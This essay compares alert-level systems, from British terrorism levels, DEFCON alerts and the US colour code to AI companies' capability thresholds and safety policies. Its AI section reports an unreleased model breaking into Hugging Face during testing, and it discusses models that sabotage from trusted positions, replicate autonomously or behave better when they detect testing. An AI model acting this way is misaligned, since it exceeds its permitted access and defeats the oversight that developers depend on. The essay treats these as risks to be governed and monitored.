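JTAC last changed the national level at the end of April 2026, raising it from substantial to severe after two Jewish men were stabbed in Golders Green, north London. ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat level update* reports that the Home Secretary confirmed the change. The level displayed above Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026) was still severe on 22 September. The separate level for Northern Ireland was substantial in June.

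In Britain, different people set the terrorism threat level and decide the response. There are three response levels. The normal level means routine security, the heightened level adds precautions that a site can sustain for a long time, and the exceptional level means maximum protection against a specific threat. Those responsible for a site choose its measures based on its weak points and how much risk they will accept, so a cathedral and a nuclear power station can take very different precautions under the same threat level. They keep the details secret because a published list would help an attacker.

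Substantial and severe usually correspond to the same response level, so the rise in April 2026 would not by itself have changed a site's response level. A rise to critical has more practical effect. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in May 2017, JTAC raised the level to critical. Soldiers then took over guard duties at some sites to free armed police, but only after the police had asked for them and the government had agreed.

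The critical level differs from severe only in timing, so it is hard to keep in place for long. JTAC raised the level to critical again on 15 September 2017, after a bomb partly exploded on a London underground train. MI5 records that JTAC lowered it to severe two days later.

### American defence readiness conditions

The American military's defence readiness conditions, or DEFCONs, run from 5 (normal) to 1 (maximum readiness for war). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, introduced them in 1959 so that every command would use the same scale. The military definitions below come from The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025). The civil measures come from the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 472d NSC Meeting*, the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in December 1960.

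| State | Military readiness | What the civil defence agency planned to do in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal, and sustainable indefinitely | Mainly internal staff work |
| DEFCON 4 | Increased intelligence watch | Mainly internal staff work |
| DEFCON 3 | Some forces above normal readiness | Mainly internal staff work |
| DEFCON 2 | A further increase, short of the maximum | Notify state governors; recall key officials from leave |
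| DEFCON 1 | The highest readiness to carry out war plans | Urge the public to prepare; send half the designated emergency staff to a relocation site |

The military definitions describe how ready the forces should be, and none mentions anything an enemy might do. Whoever gives the order decides when the situation calls for that level of readiness.

According to The Aviationist, the president, the defence secretary, the Joint Chiefs and the combatant commanders set DEFCON levels. In 1960, commanders had more freedom to do so than President Eisenhower expected. At a meeting that December, more than a year after the system began, he had to ask what DEFCON meant. Officials explained that commanders might declare one so quickly that local announcements would go out before the president heard about it. Eisenhower replied that every war starts under unexpected conditions and asked officials to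 consult the president first if at all feasible.

Allies also had a say in alert decisions. In January 1960, NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, sought approval for its plan to adopt the new conditions. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, withheld formal approval of a matching Canadian alert for two days.

The first DEFCON alert, in May 1960, was poorly communicated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had walked out of a summit in Paris over an American spy plane, and Defence Secretary Thomas Gates ordered DEFCON 3 from there as a precaution. People in Denver noticed the military activity and jammed the switchboards with calls. The civil defence agency then announced that the alert was a test exercise. At a briefing in December, President Eisenhower said the alert had really been a drill, and the briefing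 officer replied that nobody had called it one.

Commands can be at different levels because they face different dangers. In August 1976, for example, American forces in South Korea went to DEFCON 3 after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes. Smithsonian Magazine counts at least a dozen alerts in limited areas since 1959, some of which commanders imposed on their own units. It lists only four worldwide alerts, in May 1960, October 1962, October 1973 and September 2001.

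### October 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba and that American ships would blockade the island. Most American commands went to DEFCON 3, but Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, went to DEFCON 2, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* places SAC's move within hours of the speech, while other accounts place it on 24 October.

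By 24 October SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready for use against Soviet targets. It kept 65 armed bombers in the air at all times. Only a few of the newest missiles, the Minutemen, were available, and contractors had to stay at the sites to keep them ready. SAC remained on high alert until 24 November, almost four weeks after Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

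The Soviets easily noticed the alert. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, spoke to the crews about their readiness over the radio in plain English, where the Soviets could hear him. Burr and Kimball (2022) write in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that the Soviet Union also raised its nuclear alert level, though not as high.

On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that, with everything at combat readiness, Soviet forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. The alert made that mistake more plausible because SAC had nuclear bombers in the air.

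### October 1973

The 1973 alert came near the end of Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, when Israeli forces had trapped an Egyptian army despite a cease-fire. On the evening of 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Washington a letter proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union enforce the cease-fire together. He added that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone.

Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and other senior officials met without President Nixon at 10:40 p.m. and chose DEFCON 3 about 50 minutes later. These times come from The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*, a first-hand account by a Soviet Foreign Ministry official. The official writes that Nixon was asleep, while Burr and Kimball write that Nixon was drunk.

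The Air Force loaded nuclear weapons onto B-52 bombers on Guam, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that 99.5% of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert, though crews kept nearly all of these missiles ready to launch in peacetime too. Kissinger's group doubted that Soviet leaders would notice the DEFCON change quickly enough, so it also alerted a division of paratroopers and sent aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean.

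The doubt was misplaced, because Soviet intelligence soon reported the alert. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, was discussing it five hours after the decision in Washington, with the Foreign Ministry official in the room. Brezhnev was indignant and could not see how the letter was a threat. The defence minister wanted to call up 50,000 to 70,000 men, and the head of the KGB said that they should have answered "mobilization with mobilization". Then Brezhnev suggested not responding, and most of the others agreed, mainly because Soviet forces were not prepared for military action.

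Kissinger later wrote that the Americans had needed to shock Moscow into abandoning a unilateral move. The Soviet official says the general staff had no plan for such a move, and that the alert's main result was to delay a speech by Brezhnev by a day. Burr and Kimball likewise call Brezhnev's letter a bluff and the alert an overreaction.

Newer evidence suggests that the Soviet side was somewhat less passive. In an article extracted in Daily Alert, the historian Sergey Radchenko reports that Brezhnev asked the Politburo to consider stationing a naval force off Tel Aviv or letting Egypt strike deep into Israel. According to Russia Matters' summary of the article, Radchenko still blames "bad crisis management" rather than a Soviet plan to undermine American influence. The alert may have strengthened the case for caution in Moscow, but the official's account gives little reason to think it stopped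 an invasion.

### How an opponent reads an alert

A DEFCON level is a state of military readiness, so raising it means putting weapons on aircraft and crews at their posts. These preparations look much the same to an opponent whether they are for defence or attack, and the opponent may start preparing too. Raising the level on a false alarm can therefore create the danger that the alert was meant to guard against, whereas raising a hurricane's category does not make the storm stronger.

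A simple model shows how much depends on the reply. If each side matches a fraction k of any increase in the other's readiness, an initial increase of r by one side eventually grows to

$$\frac{r}{1 - k^2}$$

If k is one half, the final increase is a third larger than the first. If k is nine tenths, it is more than five times as large, and if k is 1, it never stops growing. In 1973, Brezhnev decided not to respond, which amounted to setting k at zero.

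Governments also raise readiness so that the other side will see it. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) describes how, in the 1950s and early 1960s, the United States put forces on alert "almost routinely" to deter opponents or support its diplomacy. Preparing for war is expensive and visible, which makes it both more convincing and more alarming than a diplomatic note.

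Nixon tried to have the first effect without the second in October 1969. There was no crisis with the Soviet Union, but he secretly ordered an alert, hoping Moscow would press North Vietnam to make concessions in the Vietnam War. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, explain that Nixon wanted to test the "madman theory", the idea that opponents give way to a leader who seems capable of anything. In a memo to Nixon, *Test of U.S. Military Readiness* (US Department of Defense, 1969), the defence secretary promised actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets, but not threatening".

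SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska on 18-hour flights, but the Soviet Union did nothing to help with Vietnam. Burr and Kimball suggest that Moscow may have found the alert pointless or not credible. The memo's aim may have been impossible, because an alert that carries no threat gives the other side little reason to change its policy.

In November 1983 the Americans had to interpret a Soviet alert. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated a nuclear war, a Soviet air army in Europe began preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) recounts how Leonard Perroots, an American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, saw reports of Soviet activity and decided not to raise readiness in return. Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack,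 but if they did, matching their alert would have been the worst response.

It can help to explain an alert directly to other governments. On 11 September 2001 Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered DEFCON 3. Smithsonian Magazine notes that a worldwide alert was poorly suited to the attacks. National security adviser Condoleezza Rice later recalled telling Russian president Vladimir Putin that American forces were going on alert. Putin already knew, and was standing Russian forces down from an exercise. The conversation was possible partly because neither government suspected the other of the attacks.

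### Checking a judgement

Anyone with the data could work out whether an American county met the criteria for the high COVID-19 level, but people without access to secret intelligence cannot check in the same way whether "severe" was the right terrorism threat level for Britain in April 2026.

The wording of the levels also makes them hard to check. British intelligence analysts have a standard scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55–75% and "highly likely" means 80–90%, but the published threat levels include neither the percentages nor a period of time. If severe meant an 85% chance of an attack within six months, the chance of three half-years in a row without one would be only about 0.3%, and outsiders could conclude from such a run that the assessment was too high. Without a stated period, they can't conclude that from a quiet year at severe. Even with a stated period, there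 might have been no attacks because the police stopped them.

In late May 2005, JTAC lowered the national threat level, which was then secret, because it knew of no group with both the intent and the ability to attack Britain. On 7 July, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the secret evidence and concluded in 2006 that the decision had not been unreasonable given what JTAC knew. It also thought the lower level was unlikely to have affected the chances of preventing the attack. But it asked for more openness about the system, and the government began publishing the threat level that August.

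The committee could judge whether JTAC had reasoned sensibly, but it could not tell from a single attack whether JTAC's estimate of the probability was too low, because an attack with a 10% chance of happening will sometimes happen.

The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an outside panel with access to secret files, reviewed Able Archer in 1990. Its report, which was not made public until 2015, found that the officers in charge had done the right thing on instinct, not because they had been well briefed. The National Security Archive reports that the CIA also admitted intelligence failures. These findings support leaving room for judgement, since a rule requiring NATO to match Soviet readiness would have raised the danger, but they also give reason to doubt how good that judgement is likely to be.

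Secrecy can keep the reason for an alert in dispute. Many accounts of the 1973 alert focus on Brezhnev's letter, but JTA, a Jewish news agency, reports that declassified CIA briefings point to a Soviet ship that American intelligence believed was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. Decision-makers may also leave things out of their own accounts. The National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) describes documents showing that Kissinger had secretly let Israel breach the cease-fire, which helped to cause the crisis. Kissinger's book about the crisis, published that year, does not discuss this. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force in 2009 censored the fact that there had been a DEFCON 3 alert in 1973, although it had been public knowledge for decades.

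Outsiders can check expert judgement if analysts record a probability and a date. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) tested more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The forecasts were accurate overall, and when the analysts erred, they tended to be underconfident. JTAC could privately attach a probability and a period to each threat level, count foiled plots separately, and let a body such as the Intelligence and Security Committee publish the results.

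## Levels keyed to what a system could do: AI safety levels

British analysts weigh both what terrorists can do and what they intend, while AI companies have keyed their alert levels mainly to *capability*, meaning what a model could do for someone determined to get the most out of it, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Anthropic published the first such scheme in September 2023, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones.

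### The case for capability

Health officials learn how dangerous a new virus is by watching it infect people, but an AI developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, when it hasn't yet harmed anyone. For example, biologists can check whether the model's advice would get a student past the steps where attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen usually fail.

Unlike a hurricane forecaster, the developer also controls what it rates. It can delay a model's release, block certain answers or restrict access to vetted customers, though it has far less influence over how many people want to build a weapon.

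Safeguards take time to build, which is a reason to start before any harm appears. Anthropic set out stricter safeguards in 2023 and activated them 20 months later, in May 2025, although it did not need them for all of that time. Some safeguards are useless if they come late. Better security won't recover a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) after thieves have copied them.

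People can also agree on a rule about capability while disagreeing about what future models will be able to do. Someone who thinks that no model will ever help to make a biological weapon can accept a rule that applies only if one does, because they expect it never to apply. This makes such rules easy to sign, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company will do once the condition is met.

### The if-then design of 2023

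Laboratories that handle microbes work at four biosafety levels. The organism determines the level, which in turn determines the precautions. At level 1, staff grow harmless bacteria on an open bench. At level 4, people working with Ebola virus typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

Anthropic borrowed this arrangement for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for instance, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) says it defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

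Each level was an if-then commitment: if a model could do X, Anthropic had to have safeguards Y in place or pause.

Unlike a laboratory, which knows which organism it has ordered, an AI developer has to discover what its model can do while training is making the model stronger. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a safety margin. The company would test its models each time their *effective compute* (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. It would set its warning tests so that a model just short of triggering them would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, so the next test, at four times as much, would come in time to warn Anthropic.

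The scheme worked only if the sixfold estimate was right. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, because nobody could yet predict it with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure from the policy that month.

### From a ladder to a list

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), "ASL-3" could describe either a model or its safeguards until October 2024. Version 2.0 limited the term to safeguards and separately listed the capabilities that called for them. This lets the company respond to a model that is dangerous in only one field by matching its safeguards to that ability, without reclassifying the whole model.

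In the same version, Anthropic turned the trigger for *autonomous replication and adaptation*, roughly a model's ability to obtain money and computers, copy itself and keep running without human help, into a checkpoint. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought the level of ability it had first set justified ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI has not made this ability a trigger either, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists it as a subject for research.

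Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic determined whether a model had reached a threshold. Tests fixed in advance might miss a new danger or exaggerate an old one, so the company would instead have to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It had found that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might become capable in biology a year before or after it became capable in research. Anthropic decided instead to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Europe's disease agency had earlier faced a similar problem with influenza and responded by using ten separate ratings.

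### Version 3 and the duty to argue

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed that commitment. It also replaced the lists of controls for future levels, which Anthropic now considered "overly rigid", with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for safeguards it already has in place.

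Anthropic also separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, has four thresholds.

| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
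| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses; advise governments on early detection | The same, even for well-funded teams |
| Commit sabotage from a trusted position, such as inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | AI systems will not sabotage things in ways that make a later global catastrophe much likelier |
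| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Pursue ambitious security projects; log and analyse all important AI development; get outside review | Neither state-backed users, nor malicious staff, nor the AI systems themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. For automated research it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk, and it does not guarantee how safe the result will be.

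Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", in which they passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. Such unclear results were unlikely to persuade governments and rivals to act, which was one purpose of the thresholds. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Some later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND had concluded in a report on protecting model weights that its highest security standard was not currently achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

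All this rests on the claim that if a careful developer pauses and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. That argument depends on how the careful developer affects the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull its rivals toward better practices, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the acceleration reduces safety more than the better practices improve it, the case for staying in the race fails.

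Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the other, there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good safeguards, and Anthropic would wait until its own matched theirs. Neither situation is the one that worries the company most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

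GovAI was most concerned about the lost pause commitment, because a pause would have been a more credible signal of danger than a published report. It also notes that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, since a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now starts with modest safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started with demanding ones that it could relax if others fell short. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

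Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up with development. Its policy allowed but did not require this. The pause is evidence against the prediction that a company without a binding commitment will never stop, but a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume when it chooses.

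### What an argument looks like

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims about risk have taken the place of a list of controls. The part on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour without anyone noticing. Four other claims support it. Experience with earlier models and Anthropic's tests of the current ones each indicate that such misalignment is "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately bad training and an analysis of the actual training each indicate that it is "somewhat unlikely".

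The conclusion is stronger than any of its four supports, which is justified if they are independent. If each support cut the odds to a third of their previous value, all four would cut them to 1/81 of the original. But if a model can tell when people are testing it and behaves better then, several supports could fail together, and the odds might fall only to around a third. Anthropic lists this kind of awareness among the limits of its analysis.

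A checklist would be easier to verify, since an outsider can check whether a company has installed a particular control. An argument can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the list, but someone has to judge whether it is good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgment at Anthropic. The company must get an outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or if its oversight trust asks for one. Anthropic says the best judges would be third parties with authority over all the leading developers.

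### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels, High and Critical, for each risk of severe harm it tracks. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

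OpenAI first used the upper level in September 2026, when it designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. By then the company was already rewriting the framework, after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

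This is a serious problem for using capability as a trigger. Capability triggers are appealing in large part because a developer can test for danger before anyone gets hurt. Here the test itself did harm, and the safeguard was missing because it depended on an estimate of capability that was too low. OpenAI has since required monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for every model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Because the cutoff is an existing model, staff can apply it before they know exactly what a new model can do.

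OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a lower level in April 2026. Its Critical Capability Levels mark the most serious dangers, and the new Tracked Capability Levels sit below them. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reaching a Tracked Capability Level triggers an assessment and proportionate safeguards. A lower level of this kind makes a false alarm less disruptive, because a company that is unsure about a model can respond without declaring an emergency.

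METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, only eight of which had conditions for halting development. The other four set capability thresholds and the safeguards each would require, but did not say what the company would do if those safeguards were not ready.

### Training compute and other measurable triggers

The threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, needs no test of ability. For most language models, a good approximation of the total is

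$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the line. With 200 billion parameters it takes 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and is over it.

A developer knows a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator with the same records will get the same figure. EU law uses compute as a filter for deciding which developers to examine. Developers whose models exceed the threshold must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, but they may argue that their model is an exception. The European Commission may also apply the same duties to models below the threshold.

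A compute threshold goes out of date as a measure of danger because algorithms become more efficient. In its policy, Anthropic gives the example of efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that once needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations with about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, far below the threshold. OpenAI uses the legal compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, but its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

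At the end of November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on a series of limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that one metric would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of about four, and lower is better. Like a hurricane's central pressure, perplexity is a single reading that may track overall strength, but it cannot distinguish a biological danger from a cybersecurity one. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests and has not set the thresholds.

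Levels could also be keyed to the speed of development. If two companies build equally capable models, one in two years and the other in two months, the second has had much less time to prepare safeguards. A danger that doubles faster needs an earlier threshold in any alert system, and a level based on capability alone does not allow for this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a separate policy on the pace of research. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits as well.

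### Keying levels to estimated risk

The main alternative to basing levels on capability is basing them on risk, meaning how likely a model is to cause harm and how much. A model that could help make a biological weapon is less dangerous if only 50 vetted researchers can use it than if it is on a public website. It is more dangerous still if anyone can download its weights, though its capability is the same in all three cases. Using risk would also let a company compare different threats, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, on one scale.

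Companies already appeal to risk without quantifying it. In its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and Google DeepMind (2025) describes deciding explicitly whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies the size of the harm but not the probability at which it becomes intolerable.

The objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, that a model adds one in 10,000 to each one's chance of success, and that a success would kill a million people. The model then adds

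$$100 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$$

expected deaths a year. If the added chance could be ten times lower or higher, the answer lies anywhere between 1,000 and 100,000, before allowing for doubts about the other two numbers. Experiments can narrow the range, but slowly. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

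A company that estimates its own risk can also choose what to compare it with. If five developers offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, even though the five together may pose a great danger. Anthropic's policy allows such arguments, but the board and the oversight trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on them. The company also promises to say when it considers the total risk high.

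A developer could instead use a risk estimate to set a capability threshold, then test for the capability. With the numbers above, a limit of 100 expected deaths a year would let a model add at most one in a million to each attempt's chance of success. Biologists would then have to decide what a model at that limit could do, and design a test for it. The threshold would be no more accurate than the estimate behind it, but the developer could publish it before it had a finished model to sell, when it would have less reason to choose a convenient number.

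## Doing without standing levels: the end of the US colour code

A terrorism threat level, unlike a hurricane category, is in force every day, whether or not officials have learned anything new. Some critics think a standing level is a mistake, whatever it is based on. They want governments to issue warnings only when they know something specific, and to tell the people concerned what the threat is, where it is and what to do about it. The United States had a standing public level for terrorism from 2002 to 2011, then replaced it with warnings of this kind.

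### Five colours

President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. His directive, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, suggested general measures for federal agencies at each level, to be taken in addition to those for the levels below.

| Level | Risk of attack | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Green (low) | Low | Train staff; check buildings for weak points |
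| Blue (guarded) | General | Test emergency communications; review procedures |
| Yellow (elevated) | Significant | Watch critical sites more closely; coordinate plans with neighbouring areas |
| Orange (high) | High | Work with police and the National Guard; consider moving or cancelling public events |
| Red (severe) | Severe | Send in specialist teams; restrict transport; close public buildings |

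The definitions were nearly circular, since a "high" condition meant a high risk. The Attorney General chose the level based on how credible, well corroborated, specific and grave the threat was. The Secretary of Homeland Security took over the job in 2003. A level could cover the whole country or just one region or industry.

The directive required federal agencies to write their own protective measures and report on them to the president every year, but only encouraged governors, mayors and other leaders to review theirs. An official who had worked on the system's design told Shapiro and Cohen, for their article *Color Bind* (2007), that agencies and local governments were supposed to spend the first year working out what they would do at each level, so that the White House could choose a level knowing what would follow. But the agencies and local governments had more pressing work and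 never developed the protocols.

### What the colours left out

The government put the whole country on orange five times between September 2002 and January 2004, for 98 days in all. *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes what states learned from the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) during the last three of these alerts. In March 2003, 35 of 42 states received general information about the threat, but only eight received information about particular sites or events, and six about timing. By the alert that December, 15 states received information about particular sites or events, and 17 about timing.

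In May 2003 DHS issued an advisory with the orange alert. It listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels, railways and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID on their telephones.

Shapiro and Cohen explain why vagueness mattered so much. Under the American constitution, the federal government could not simply order states, cities and companies to take precautions, so an alert had to convince them that precautions were worth the money. For the owner of one possible target, the chance of being hit is roughly

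$$P(\text{hit}) = \frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert})}{N}$$

where N is the number of targets that the alert covers. Suppose that an alert means a one in ten chance of an attack, and that extra guards for a building would cost $20,000 and would certainly prevent any loss. If the alert covers 1,000 buildings, the owner's risk is one in 10,000, and the guards are worth hiring only if an attack would cost the owner more than $200 million. If it covers 20 buildings, the risk is one in 200 and the figure falls to $4 million. A nationwide alert covers far more than 1,000 buildings.

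The government could also have made alerts more persuasive by earning trust, which would have raised the numerator of the fraction, but it lost trust instead. In February 2003 the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red. In July 2005, after the London bombings, DHS raised the level for public transport while saying it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later it lowered the level because it had no specific information. By mid-2007 there had been eight orange alerts, and none had ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell.

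Other critics doubted that any single level could work. In *Colors of incompetency at homeland security*, David Schanzer contrasts terrorism with forest fires, whose risk officials can judge from how dry the brush is. The American Psychological Association objected in 2002 that the colours mixed up how likely an attack was with how bad it would be. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, Schneier (2009) argues that an alert which frightens people without giving them anything to do is ineffective and helps terrorists by spreading fear.

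### What orange cost

In March 2003, with the country on orange alert and the invasion of Iraq under way, the U.S. Conference of Mayors surveyed cities about their extra security spending. According to Government Technology's *Cities Projected to Spend Nearly $70 Million Per Week on Homeland Security*, 145 cities were spending a total of $21.4 million a week. The Conference projected nearly $70 million a week for all 1,185 cities with more than 30,000 people. These figures covered only new spending, so they excluded the cost of moving an officer from anti-gang work to guard a public building.

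*In One Door, Out The Other*, in American City & County, reports some of the survey's results. Dividing them by population shows how differently cities responded to the same colour.

| City | Extra cost per week | Cost per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | $2.25 million | $5.40 |
| Fresno | $1.5 million | $3.51 |
| San Francisco | $2.6 million | $3.35 |
| Los Angeles | $2.5 million | $0.68 |
| New York | $5 million | $0.62 |
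| Baltimore | $300,000 | $0.46 |

An orange alert did not indicate how much security a city should add. New York had probably raised its everyday security so much since 2001 that it had less to add, but Fresno, an inland farming centre in California, still seems unlikely to have needed more than five times as much extra protection per resident as New York.

GAO doubted that anyone could generalise from the mayors' survey. The survey also could not separate the cost of the alert from the cost of the war, and the mayors were asking for federal money at the time. The Southeast Missourian's *Terrorism alert bills pile up for state and local officials* reported that New Hampshire, Colorado and many smaller cities had no additional costs during a later alert.

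The federal cost is even less certain. Carafano and Zuckerman (2010), in *The Current Threat Level*, cite an estimate of $1 billion for each week at orange. That looks too high. In the May 2003 alert, 15 agencies reported extra costs to GAO, and none reported more than about $3.7 million a day. If all 15 had spent that much, the total would still have been under $400 million a week. However, GAO warned that the agencies' figures were incomplete, and the $1 billion estimate may include the cost of staff moved from other work.

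### The 2009 task force

By 2009 the colours were of little use. DHS had last changed them in August 2006, when it raised the level to red for flights from Britain after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still showed yellow for the country and orange for all flights in November 2010. Thomas and Ryan (2011), in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*, report that officials had found they could tailor security without changing the colour.

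In July 2009 Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, asked a task force of governors, mayors, police chiefs, former security officials and others to review the colour code. Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes* reproduces its main findings. The task force found public indifference to the system at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence" in it. It wanted the department to alert only the region or industry under threat, give people steps they could take, and explain afterwards what had become of the threat.

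The task force's members split evenly over whether to keep the colours. Half thought them clear and powerful, and half thought they had lost too much credibility to save. They may also have disagreed about having levels at all. In the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force's co-chair Fran Townsend describes an equal split over whether to keep "a color or other gradated system". If DHS did keep levels, the task force wanted three instead of five. The lowest would be "guarded", and the alert would automatically return to that level unless officials could justify keeping it higher.

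The task force was much more positive about the system's value to institutions than to the public. It called the detailed planning of protective measures the system's "significant success". Thousands of local agencies, police forces, fire departments and companies had worked with DHS on what to do at higher levels, and many had written their own plans. Much of the planning that the designers had wanted in the first year evidently happened later and piecemeal.

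### Alerts with an end date

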